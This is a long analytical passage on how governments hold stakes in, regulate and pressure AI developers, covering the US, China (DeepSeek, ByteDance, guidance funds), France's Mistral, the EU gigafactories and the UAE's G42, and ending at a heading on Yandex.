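Sanders also wants the public to be able to slow AI down. With exactly half the votes, his commission could block any proposal that needed a majority, but could not pass one alone. Its directors would have to pursue aims such as public safety and worker welfare even against the company's financial interests, and shareholders could not sue them for doing so. These duties are much stronger than those of a public benefit corporation's directors.

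The commission would own half of every large American developer, so in principle it could slow them all down together, which no single company's board can do. American Action Forum warns that a common owner in every boardroom could weaken competition, and federal law already bars people from serving as directors of two competing firms. The bill forbids the commission to coordinate how the companies compete, but it is unclear whether that would rule out a joint safety pause. Even if a pause were allowed, Chinese developers would be free to continue.

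Some critics on the left share Bernie Sanders's aims but doubt that ownership would achieve them. In *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue that a government with trillions of dollars in AI stocks would want to protect the companies' profits, and that Norway's oil investments have held back its climate policy. They would rather tax AI and have public institutions build their own models, as Switzerland has done with Apertus. The Norwegian example is weaker than it looks, because Norway also taxes oil profits at 78% and would depend on oil even if it owned no shares. A heavy tax on AI could likewise make a government somewhat dependent on AI companies' profits.

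### Favours and conflicts of interest

A stake in one company gives officials a reason to treat its rivals worse. If the government had owned 5% of OpenAI and none of Anthropic in February 2026, the Pentagon's break with Anthropic would have looked much more self-interested, whatever the real motive. Equal stakes in all the leading developers would reduce this problem but leave smaller competitors at a disadvantage. The American Action Forum expects companies to use their government-appointed directors to lobby for rules that keep newcomers out.

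Companies may offer shares for the same reason. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* raises the possibility that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wants Trump's friendship or government contracts, though Altman says the aim is to share AI's gains with Americans. Giving up 5% could be worthwhile for a company worth $852 billion if it got lighter regulation in return.

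Officials can have private interests too. Accounts in Trump's name began buying Intel shares in March 2026, months after the government's investment had pushed up the price. Nobody has alleged insider trading, and the White House says his children manage the trust that holds his assets.

The conflict is greatest for a regulator. If a safety order cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, a 5% stake would lose about $4.3 billion on paper, and the public could see that loss more easily than an accident the order had prevented. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) notes that a stake would give the government a financial reason to help AI companies grow, a goal that already fits Trump's light approach to regulation. DeHaven objects that the government also buys from these companies, investigates them and can prosecute them, so it cannot be neutral if it owns part of them.

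The Commerce Department already has this conflict because it holds the Intel shares and also administers export controls, which affect where Intel and its competitors can sell. Trump seems to judge the investment mainly by its price. In May 2026 he said he "should have asked for more" of Intel (Malay Mail, 2026), and in September he boasted that the stake was worth about $60 billion.

Congress could reduce the conflict by putting non-voting shares in an independent fund and giving any veto to a safety regulator that receives none of the profits. Sanders's bill gives one commission control of both the votes and the money. The commissioners would have a legal duty to put the public first, but they would also know that blocking a profitable model could shrink the next payment to every household.

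## How Chinese technology companies are tied to state aims

The size of a state's shareholding is a poor guide to how closely a company must follow officials' wishes. The US government owns about a tenth of Intel but must nearly always vote with Intel's board. In China, a state fund with 1% of a company's main subsidiary can appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors and veto some of its decisions. Chinese officials also have power over companies in which the state owns nothing, because they decide which chatbots companies may release to the public, buy a great deal of AI, and can keep researchers from leaving the country.

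### Guidance funds

A government guidance fund is a Chinese investment fund that uses public money to attract private investment to industries the state favours. A ministry or city contributes the first part, a professional manager raises the rest from companies and banks, and the fund buys shares in young businesses. Cities often require the manager to invest a multiple of the city's contribution locally. A start-up that wants the money may have to open an office or factory in the city, but the fund seldom runs the company.

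The announced sums are much larger than the real ones. Ngor Luong, Zachary Arnold and Ben Murphy of CSET compared the two in *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds* (2021), using Chinese-language sources. By early 2020 officials had set up 1,741 funds with a combined target of 11 trillion yuan. The funds had raised 4.76 trillion, or

4.76 ÷ 11 ≈ 43%

of the target. Some of that came from state banks and state-owned companies, so the private share was smaller still. The shortfall doesn't show that the funds chose bad companies, and some were still raising money. But anyone who reads the target as money available for Chinese technology will more than double the true figure.

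In *Investing with the Government* (2024), Emanuele Colonnelli, Bo Li and Ernest Liu tested whether investment firms want the state as a partner. Working with a company that serves China's venture capital and private equity industry, they showed fund managers profiles of imaginary investors and asked how much they would like to work with each. They varied the profiles at random, so a government investor and a private one could be alike in every other respect. The researchers used the ratings to match managers with real investors, which gave the managers a reason to answer honestly. In a parallel survey, investors rated managers. The two groups together managed nearly $1 trillion.

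On average, the managers disliked investors with government ties. This dislike was strongest at the best-performing firms and absent at government-owned ones. Managers' answers to further questions suggested that the main reason was political interference in decisions. Because the profiles were random, the result can't simply reflect government investors backing different firms. However, it measures what managers wanted and is little evidence of how companies fare after taking the money. If the strongest firms are the most reluctant, guidance funds will tend to have the most influence over companies with few other offers.

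*Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Martin Beraja, Wenwei Peng, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, 2024) traces $184 billion that government funds invested in 9,623 Chinese AI firms between 2000 and 2023. The funds spread their money more widely across the country than private investors did and often picked firms with weaker records, but private investors tended to invest in the same firms afterwards. This is consistent with government funds giving unknown firms a first chance, but it could also mean that private investors value a firm's political backing more than its technology.

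### DeepSeek's new shareholders

DeepSeek, the Hangzhou company whose cheap V3 and R1 models startled the AI industry in early 2025, began without state money or venture capital. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, funded it entirely through his hedge fund, High-Flyer, as Dina (2026) recounts in *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*. Liang accepted outside investment in 2026 to pay for computing capacity and better employee benefits, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (2026).

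China's national AI fund joined DeepSeek's first round of outside investment, which closed in June. The fund was set up in January 2025 and has 60 billion yuan, much of it from the third of China's national chip funds. It invested about 980 million yuan (some $140 million) in DeepSeek, according to *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (Zheng, 2026), a Chinese news report on the company's investors. That was less than 2% of the round. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, invested about 20 billion yuan, the internet company Tencent about 10 billion and the battery maker CATL about 5 billion.

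Company records from July list the fund as the owner of about 0.28% of DeepSeek, as the Securities Times' *DeepSeek完成首轮融资 多家A股公司间接参股* (2026) reports. The two figures together imply a price for the whole company of

0.98 billion ÷ 0.0028 = 350 billion yuan,

which is almost exactly what a luggage maker's stock-exchange filing implies that another investor paid. The state apparently got no discount.

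The national AI fund holds its shares in DeepSeek directly. The other outside investors put their money into a partnership that Liang manages, and they have no votes in DeepSeek. The fund's 0.28% stake is too small to decide a vote, but Chinese company law lets any direct shareholder of a limited company such as DeepSeek ask to inspect its account books. The fund may therefore be able to learn more about the company than Tencent can, although Tencent invested ten times as much.

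| | First round, June 2026 | Second round, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised | About 51 billion yuan | About 105.5 billion yuan |
| Value of DeepSeek afterwards | About 350 billion yuan | About 615.5 billion yuan |
| Stake of the investors' partnership | 8.52% | 17.3% |
| Reported state money | 0.98 billion yuan from the national AI fund, and indirect stakes of state banks | 27% of the round |
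| Investors with votes | The national AI fund | None |

State investors took a larger part in the second round. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) names the state-owned telephone companies China Mobile and China Telecom among them. Another Yicai article, Liu Xiaojie's *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？* (2026), cites media reports that state capital supplied 27% of the money. If so, the second round gave state investors an indirect interest of about

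0.27 × 17.3% ≈ 4.7%

of DeepSeek. OpenAI reportedly offered Washington a stake of about the same size. But the Chinese stake belongs to several organisations with their own commercial interests, and Liang controls the partnership that holds it.

People involved told Yang (2026), in *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地*, that investors who asked for changes to these terms found almost no willingness to negotiate, and that at least one state investor stayed out because its own rules didn't allow it to join such a partnership. A company that investors are eager to own can evidently dictate terms even to the state's investors, roughly as one would expect from Colonnelli, Li and Liu's results.

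DeepSeek has not published the agreements, so it could have made a private promise to the national AI fund. Public evidence shows that the government holds a small direct stake and a much larger indirect one without votes, but not that it has a board seat or a veto. The company is preparing to list in Shanghai, which will require it to disclose more and will let securities regulators delay or refuse the listing.

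### One per cent and a seat on the board

Special management shares are China's version of the golden share. In 2020 a company linked to a fund of the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, paid about 10.7 million yuan for 1% of the main Chinese subsidiary of Weibo, a social media company. The stake gave the investor one of three board seats and a veto over some decisions about content and financing. In 2021 a similar investor took 1% of a subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and also appointed a director.

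These shares mainly give an official a say in what a company publishes. The rights cover the subsidiaries that hold the Chinese media licences, the business the regulator cares most about, but do not formally extend to the whole group. ByteDance has said the stake does not affect TikTok outside China. The regulator's fund is not among the DeepSeek investors that Chinese media have identified.

Communist Party committees are far more common. The party's constitution calls for a party branch wherever three or more members work, and company law requires firms to provide the conditions for party activities. By the party's count, 1.88 million private firms had party organisations at the end of 2017, or 73% of the total. China had more than 20 million registered private companies at the time, so the 73% figure must exclude most of them, probably the smallest.

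In a state-owned company, the party committee discusses major decisions before the board does. Its formal role in a private company is weaker. There it recruits members, organises study of party policy and encourages the firm to obey the law, but it has no general right to overrule managers. Many committees probably do little beyond meetings and charity work. However, they also give officials a contact inside the company, and the party secretary is often a senior executive.

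Regulators can change a company's behaviour more directly by shutting down its products. In April 2018 they closed a popular ByteDance joke app for vulgar content. Zhang Yiming, the founder, publicly apologised for neglecting socialist values and promised to strengthen the party's work in the company and increase its content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000. ByteDance already had a party committee, but it made these commitments only after losing the app.

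### Permission to open a chatbot

Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service able to influence opinion. This rule covers nearly every chatbot. A 2024 technical standard describes the tests. The company writes at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from commercial secrets to threats to state power, and at least 90% of a sample of answers must be acceptable. It also writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse 95% of those it receives. The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024.

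In practice, registration works as a licence, because a Chinese company that releases an unregistered chatbot risks losing it. The requirement makes developers train their models to avoid political subjects, and it lets officials delay a product without owning a share in the company or signing a contract with it. In the United States, by contrast, Trump's order of June 2026 disclaims any power to require approval before release.

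The rules are less useful against other dangers because they mostly concern the content that models produce for the public, and they exempt systems that a company only researches or uses internally. A developer could therefore train a model that is very good at hacking and use it internally without registering it. Chinese officials have informal ways to find out, but from registration alone they would know little more about internal use than American officials do.

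### State customers and scarce chips

The best evidence that state purchasing helps Chinese AI companies comes from facial recognition. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023) links the industry's firms to their police contracts. A firm that works for the police can train its software on surveillance video, and it gets more video in a city with many cameras. The paper compares firms whose contracts gave them a lot of data with firms whose contracts gave them little, before and after each contract began. Firms with data-rich contracts went on to write substantially more software for commercial customers. The effect is unlikely to come from the money alone, since both groups had won police work.

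In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the three economists and Andrew Kao examined why police were buying surveillance technology. They matched 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with records of almost 3 million government contracts. Local purchases of facial recognition and cameras rose in the quarter after an incident, and later unrest was lower where police had bought more. The suppliers produced about 49% more software in the two years after winning a contract. In this market, a company can serve state aims without being ordered to, because it sells tools for political control.

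This finding may not carry over to language models, which learn mostly from text and code. Police video gives DeepSeek no obvious advantage. State customers also don't have to pay for a model whose weights anyone can download. In February 2025 Futian, a district of Shenzhen, gave clerical work to 70 "AI employees" based on DeepSeek's model, and it could have done so without DeepSeek's help.

Officials have a stronger hold over companies when it comes to computing power because it is scarce. Liang told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% of America's computing power, according to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026). The paper also reports that the four largest US technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI in 2025, compared with under $40 billion for their Chinese counterparts. Cities offer vouchers that pay part of a start-up's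 computing bill, and the state has built regional data centres. In exchange, officials want companies to use Chinese chips. Reuters reported in November 2025 that new state-funded data centres had to use only Chinese chips.

Following this guidance can cause technical problems for companies. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips, and that DeepSeek returned to chips from the American company Nvidia after repeated technical failures. DeepSeek kept trying to use Huawei chips to run the finished model, which is easier than training it. Liang estimates that it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia. If the newspaper's account is right, officials were able to persuade a leading company to try their preferred supplier, but had to accept its return to an American one to avoid losing the model.

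### Data, passports and foreign investors

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with intelligence work. The Data Security Law of 2021 also requires them to help police and state security agencies obtain data, and forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without approval. A Chinese AI company that keeps its users' conversations would therefore have to hand them over to Chinese authorities on request.

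Jeremy Daum, a Yale specialist in Chinese law, has argued that foreigners read too much into the intelligence law, which is vague and limits cooperation to what other laws allow. He also thinks these limits hardly change the risk, because Chinese authorities could press a company for help without the law. That seems right, since a Chinese company has no independent court where it can resist the security services. American agencies can demand data too, but American companies can challenge their government in court, as Anthropic did when it sued the Pentagon in two courts and won in one.

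The law's reach depends on where the model runs. DeepSeek's app sends users' conversations to servers in China. If a business instead downloads the weights and runs the model on its own computers, DeepSeek receives no data that Chinese officials could demand, although the model may still have hidden flaws or give censored answers.

Officials also limit where people and technology can go. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in February 2025 that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, for fear that they would reveal secrets or that American authorities would detain them. Other reports said High-Flyer was holding the passports of some DeepSeek staff. In 2020 China added recommendation algorithms to its list of restricted exports, which gave it a veto over any sale of TikTok that included the algorithm.

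American policy also puts pressure on Chinese companies to raise money at home. Since January 2025, US rules have barred many American investments in Chinese AI or required investors to report them. Founders who might once have chosen a Californian venture firm over a guidance fund now have fewer alternatives, so the rules probably increase the Chinese state's influence over the companies they target.

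### Military-civil fusion and the evidence about AI companies

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of sharing technology, people and facilities between civilian and military organisations. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015 and took charge of a new commission to direct it in 2017. The policy opens military contracts to private companies, gives them easier access to military laboratories and standards, and encourages local governments to build joint industrial parks. It does not oblige every technology company to work for the military, although people in Washington often take the phrase to mean that it does.

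The Chinese army buys AI from a wide range of private companies. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (CSET, 2025) examined 2,857 notices of AI-related military contracts from 2023 and 2024. Of the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts, about three-quarters were newer suppliers with no reported state ownership. But the study covers only notices that the army published, which leaves out secret work, and winning two contracts doesn't show that a company is important to the army or relies on it for business.

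The evidence about the best-known AI developers is more disputed. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to Zhipu, a Beijing developer, saying it was helping to modernise the Chinese military. The Pentagon put Tencent on its list of Chinese military companies the same month. Both companies rejected the accusations. In June 2025 an unnamed American official told Reuters that DeepSeek was willingly supporting China's military and intelligence operations, and was named more than 150 times in the army's procurement records. Reuters could not verify all of this.

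Those records show that the army wants DeepSeek's models, but they are weak evidence that DeepSeek helps it. A contractor can download the weights and build them into a military system without telling anyone. In 2024, Chinese researchers connected to the army used Llama, a model from the American company Meta, to make a military intelligence tool, and this was not taken as evidence that Meta worked for the Chinese state. Army payments to DeepSeek, or DeepSeek engineers adapting a model for military use, would be much stronger evidence. The official implied this kind of direct involvement by saying "willingly", but no proof has been made public.

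Chinese and American developers both work for their own militaries, but outsiders can learn much less about the Chinese companies' military work. Nobody has reported a leading Chinese developer publicly refusing the army's terms, either, as Anthropic refused the Pentagon's.

### Arms of the state, or companies it needs

Some American critics think it is almost irrelevant that these companies are private. Yusuf Mahmood told a House committee in April 2026 that their successes are increasingly part of a state-backed campaign to steal American AI technology. CyberScoop, reporting on an earlier House investigation, describes DeepSeek as part of a state-sponsored development zone in Hangzhou with links to a state-backed laboratory. Being part of such a zone is weak evidence, since Chinese cities court technology companies as eagerly as American ones do. *Beyond Ownership* (2015), by Curtis Milhaupt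 and Wentong Zheng, argues more carefully that large Chinese companies, whether state-owned or private, succeed by staying close to the government and serving its policies, so ownership reveals little about their independence.

The treatment of Alibaba suggests that the Chinese state can control technology companies without owning shares in them. In November 2020, days after Alibaba's founder Jack Ma had criticised financial regulators, officials stopped its affiliate Ant from completing a $37 billion share sale. Alibaba paid a fine of 18.2 billion yuan the next year. Neither company could do much to resist.

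But investment in private technology companies then fell, and the government had to repair the damage. In February 2025 Xi met Ma, Liang and other founders to assure them of his support, and a law to protect private business took effect that May. Officials would have had no reason to court these founders if they could simply order innovation. Johansen and Kruck expect China to face the competence–control trade-off too, and this episode looks like an example.

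Differences between companies also count against the idea that they all follow a single command. Cheung and Wang note that ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed even though Beijing encourages open ones, and that Alibaba has released most of its Qwen models but held back a leading one to sell access to it. Chinese media reported that Alibaba's engineers wanted to publish everything, while its managers wanted the revenue. Zheng Xiaolong of the Chinese Academy of Sciences describes the division of labour as "the government sets the stage, the market operates". This is as much an official's ideal as a description, but it fits DeepSeek's history better than the view that the company is a state project.

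Most of this evidence comes from times when the companies and the state wanted much the same things, better models and less dependence on American chips. It doesn't show what would happen in a war over Taiwan, when officials might demand something that would ruin a company's foreign business and its founders would have few means of refusing. Beijing's power to stop or punish a company is well established, but its ability to tell one how to build a better model is doubtful. A foreign government worried about wartime use should pay more attention to the power to punish, even if DeepSeek's engineers make every technical choice themselves today.

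### How open weights spread Chinese models abroad

Cheung and Wang report that Chinese open models, whose weights are published, overtook American ones in downloads for the first time in 2025. Developers have made more than 100,000 variants of Qwen on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and Singapore's national AI programme built a recent model on Qwen.

Companies have their own reasons to give models away. Li Zixuan, a director at Zhipu, said that publishing weights brings fame that later brings paying customers. He also said that Americans "just don't accept" a Chinese company's online service, so an open model was its only way into the market. The state benefits too, because Chinese chipmakers can adapt their hardware to a published model, developers worldwide improve it, and the army can run it on secret data without a connection to any supplier. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026),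 a paper from a commission that advises the US Congress, leaves open whether China prefers this approach or has adapted to a shortage of chips, though both are probably true.

The fullest official American account of the trend is the *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), published in November 2026 by the House Select Committee on China and the House Homeland Security Committee, whose chairs, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, are both Republicans. The committees obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They found that American companies adopt Chinese models because the models are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026), by the Indian think tank Takshashila, finds that open models from Meta, Google and Nvidia lag behind Chinese ones in coding and other tests.

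Airbnb's assistant, built on Alibaba's Qwen model, handles roughly 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). It runs on servers in the United States, and neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer, so Alibaba earns nothing directly from Airbnb and can't switch the assistant off.

The chairs argue that Beijing is nevertheless building dependence. They cite a State Council instruction to create an open-source AI system with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy who described the approach as combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". They say state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing help Chinese developers bear heavy losses while undercutting American prices. Some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate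 separate terms.

The evidence from the three companies is the strongest because it comes from their own documents. The claims about Beijing's intentions are weaker. Academics who describe a policy may not know what the government intends, and a company may sell at a loss simply to win customers, as American start-ups do. The chairs also wrote with a policy in mind. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that their 12 recommendations include an American open-weight programme and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work. The committees consulted American frontier developers, who would gain customers from such a ban.

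The committees mainly compare Chinese AI models with Huawei's telephone equipment, which spread through rural America until Congress set up a $5 billion programme to remove it. The comparison fits only in part. The committees estimate that replacing an AI model can take months, whereas removing the equipment took years. A downloaded model would also keep working if relations with China collapsed, while Huawei's customers needed spare parts and updates. But Chinese models are harder to trace, because a business can alter and rename one and build it into products whose buyers never learn where it came from.

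Dependence on Chinese systems can also have subtler effects, even if no one cuts off supply. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that Chinese systems spread party ideology and security flaws abroad "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor quoted by Cheung and Wang, hopes that countries which adopt the models will naturally accept Chinese technical standards too. Such acceptance is plausible for a ministry that builds a national system on Qwen and trains its staff to maintain it, but less so for Airbnb, which could switch when a better free model appeared.

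The US government has begun to restrict Chinese AI models domestically. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek's technology from the computer systems of federal civilian agencies, according to the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). Private companies may still use it.

Open weights are a problem for Beijing too, because it can't recall them either. In September 2026 an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as an early version of Mythos, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release. The House committees warn that anyone can strip out the safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. Criminals could use the model against Chinese targets as easily as foreign ones.

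Chinese legal scholars have proposed sorting models into tiers. Developers would release basic models after a simple filing, the most advanced would need a security review, and a few would stay secret. The Commerce Ministry has discussed limits on the most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, though no law had followed by August. If Beijing adopted such limits, Airbnb could keep using its current version of Qwen but might have to switch to a different model when it wanted to upgrade.

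## How companies are tied to the state in Europe, the Gulf and Russia

A government that wants to avoid depending on American or Chinese AI can try to build up a domestic company. France does this with the AI developer Mistral, mainly by buying from it. In Abu Dhabi, state-linked investors own much of the technology company G42, but G42 needs American chips, so the US government also has leverage over it. The Russian state owns a majority of Sberbank, a bank that builds AI models, and used law and pressure to change the ownership of the search company Yandex.

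### Mistral's shareholders and customers

Three researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in Paris in 2023. ASML, the Dutch company that makes chip-making machines, became its largest shareholder in September 2025 with about 11%. A year later Mistral raised another €3 billion, according to Mistral AI's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. The round valued the company at a little over €21 billion, so everyone who took part bought at most

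€3 billion ÷ €21 billion ≈ 14%.

Samsung led Mistral's €3bn funding round. Bpifrance, the French state's investment bank, took part, as did Luxembourg and the Scaleup Europe Fund. *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes that fund as the European Commission's, but EQT, a private investment firm, manages it. Mistral's announcement doesn't give individual stakes. The public investors can't have gained many votes, because they shared 14% of the company with Samsung, Nvidia, BlackRock and more than a dozen others.

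The French state matters more as a customer. The armed forces ministry signed a first memorandum with Mistral in March 2025 and awarded it a three-year framework agreement that December. Marchandon reports in *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026) that the deal covers the armed forces and public bodies such as the Atomic Energy Commission, and that the software will run on France's own infrastructure. The ministry and Mistral also research robotics and embedded systems together, according to Mistral AI's *Through AMIAD, the French Ministry of Defense is advancing research with Mistral* (2026). Mistral could decline the next contract, but it would probably struggle to switch off a model already running on military computers.

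In June 2026 France's armed forces ministry declared defence AI an essential security interest (Ministère des Armées, *La France désigne l’intelligence artificielle de défense comme intérêt essentiel de sécurité*, 2026). EU treaties let a country set aside some purchasing rules to protect such interests, so the declaration may make it easier for France to buy from Mistral without inviting foreign bids.

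Civilian departments have tried Mistral's models too. The Ministère de l'Économie's *Convention de délégation de gestion* (2025) arranged for the state's digital directorate to test them in several government products until June 2026. Mistral publishes the weights of many models, but the tests used proprietary ones, which the state can get only with the company's cooperation.

French law allows the economy minister to block a non-European investor from taking control of a company that works on sensitive technologies, including AI. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model that poses a serious risk.

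Companies have also influenced governments. In 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models in the AI Act and proposed codes of conduct instead. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was then advising Mistral and owned shares in it. This doesn't prove that he changed France's position, since France had good reasons of its own to protect a promising company. But a government that wants a national champion has a motive to regulate it lightly, even if the government owns few of its shares.

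Funding is a harder problem for Mistral. Anthropic raised over 30 times as much in its November share sale and the accompanying private sale as Mistral did in its record round. French technological independence also relies on an American supplier and a Gulf investor. Mistral trains its models on Nvidia's chips, and its largest planned site, a campus near Paris announced in 2025, is a joint venture with Nvidia, Bpifrance and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company.

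### Who pays for the gigafactories, and who decides

The EU hopes to ease the shortage of computing power with up to seven "AI gigafactories", very large data centres for training and running AI models. The smaller ones would have at least 75,000 advanced AI chips each and the larger ones at least 100,000, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). The headline cost is €30 billion, two-thirds of it from private companies.

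The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) caps the EU's contribution at 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment. Member states must at least match that, and the companies pay the remaining investment and all the running costs. If the equipment cost €3 billion and both public contributions equalled the cap, the companies would pay

€3 billion × (1 − 0.17 − 0.17) = €1.98 billion.

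The regulation allowed the EU either to own part of the equipment or to buy computing time of the same value. The tender uses the second option, as Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains. The companies must therefore raise the money to build each site, but public bodies have promised to buy computing time once it opens.

| | Up to four smaller sites | Up to three larger sites |
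|---|---|---|
| EU money per site, first phase | Up to €100 million | Up to €200 million |
| EU money per site, second phase | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |

If all seven AI gigafactory sites go ahead, the first phase will cost the EU €1 billion and the second €4 billion, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026). Only the first €1 billion is firm, because the rest depends on an EU budget that governments have yet to agree. A consortium may therefore have to plan a site several times larger than the one on which it can be sure of selling computing time.

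The companies will manage the sites day to day, but each site will have a public body made up of the Commission and the states that pay for the site. The companies will need this body's approval to change who controls the site, move critical assets out of the EU, significantly change the site's purpose, or give computing time to foreign organisations that might threaten the EU's security or autonomy. These vetoes resemble those of a golden share, although the public bodies will own none of the equipment. The public bodies can also decide who uses the computing time they have bought, and may give some of it free to projects that develop open models, but they can't tell the companies which models to train with the rest of the sites' computing time.

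Member states pay at least half the public money for AI gigafactories but will not help judge the bids. *FAQs AI Gigafactories*, published by EuroHPC JU, the European supercomputing body that runs the tender, says this is partly so that nobody can attribute the choice to a state.

The tender also lets large foreign cloud companies act as anchor customers, and their services may be exempt from the site's sovereignty conditions. Open Future objects that the companies with enough demand to make the sites profitable may be the ones whose dominance Europe wants to reduce. The objection is strong for the early years, when an American anchor customer would do little to help European developers catch up. Europe would still control the data centre, which would have some value in a crisis. The processors will mostly be American too, and the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and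 Qualcomm to secure them.

An informal call initially drew 76 proposals from 16 countries, according to Digital Watch's *Europe prepares formal call for AI Gigafactory projects*. The formal tender opened in July 2026. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that it had attracted no bids by late October, when the Commission moved the November deadline to 3 December. The lack of bids is weak evidence of lost interest, because bidders on large contracts often wait until the last days. The next delay is more informative, because EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) extended the deadline for the smaller sites to February 2027 so that governments could finish their budgets and commit money.

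*Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026) describes one bid, in which Nokia would link sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden, while the cloud companies Nscale and Verda would provide the software platforms for training and running models. Officials expect to choose the winners in early 2027, and the sites then have up to 18 months to begin operating.

### G42, MGX and Abu Dhabi's plans

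In the United Arab Emirates, the national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, chairs the main AI companies, G42 and MGX. He is a brother of the president. G42, founded in 2018, builds data centres, runs cloud services for the Abu Dhabi government and helped develop Jais, an Arabic language model. Its shareholders include Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund. Mubadala and G42 set up MGX in 2024 to invest in AI and chips.

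G42 and MGX serve a plan to make the Emirates a centre of AI before oil income declines. G42 builds the industry at home, while MGX invests in leading companies abroad, including OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. MGX has also invested in Stargate, OpenAI's American data-centre project, and in January 2026 it took 15% of the new company that runs TikTok in the United States.

These stakes bring profits and good relations with American developers, but not much control. Anthropic's founders and its trust choose the company's directors, so MGX can't direct Anthropic's research. Abu Dhabi has far more say over G42, where it doesn't need to bargain with separate managers, but it could not make G42 a leading AI company without foreign chips.

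### What Washington wanted in return for chips

Since October 2023, American companies have needed a licence to ship advanced AI chips to the United Arab Emirates. US officials worried that G42, which had used Huawei equipment and invested in Chinese companies, might pass American technology to China. That December, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the *Financial Times* that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. G42's investment arm reportedly sold its Chinese holdings soon afterwards.

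In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. G42 agreed to run its AI applications on Microsoft's cloud. The companies also signed a binding assurance agreement on security, trade rules and responsible use of AI, which they had worked out with the US and UAE governments. The *New York Times* reported that G42 had to remove Chinese equipment from its operations. Smith told Reuters that if G42 broke its commitments, Microsoft could seek damages through arbitration in London.

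Microsoft thus took on some of the work of a US regulator inside a foreign company. It could see more of G42 than American officials could, but it had a reason to overlook small breaches because it wanted G42's business. The licences gave the US government a separate check, since it could withhold the next shipment of chips. That could stop a data centre, whereas a fine would do little to deter Abu Dhabi.

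The licences became more important in 2025. In May, President Trump and the Emirati president announced a huge data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, which G42 would build and American companies would mostly use. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the Emirates import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. In return, the Emirates promised to do more to stop the chips being diverted and to invest in American data centres at least as large as their own.

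Progress was slower than the announcement implied. The first licences under the new arrangement were for American companies operating in the Emirates. G42 got its own approval in November 2025, for the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, about a third of the 100,000 a year that the preliminary agreement would have given it. The approval was subject to security and reporting requirements. In January 2026 the Emirates joined Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on chip and AI supply chains.

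US pressure clearly changed G42's choice of suppliers, because the company gave up Chinese equipment and investments it had previously wanted. It is less clear how long this influence will last, because it depends on G42 continuing to need newer chips. The US government can block future chip sales, but it can't easily take back the chips already running in Abu Dhabi. The agreements also bind G42 more tightly than they bind the Emirates, which still trade heavily with China.

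Abu Dhabi has some influence in Washington too. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2026 that a company backed by Sheikh Tahnoon had agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency business, days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025. The White House denied any conflict of interest. Nobody has shown that the purchase affected the chip licences, and the US had commercial reasons to approve them. But how strict a supplier's conditions are depends on the officials who grant the licences, and those officials worked for a president whose family had received Emirati money.

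### The special share in Yandex

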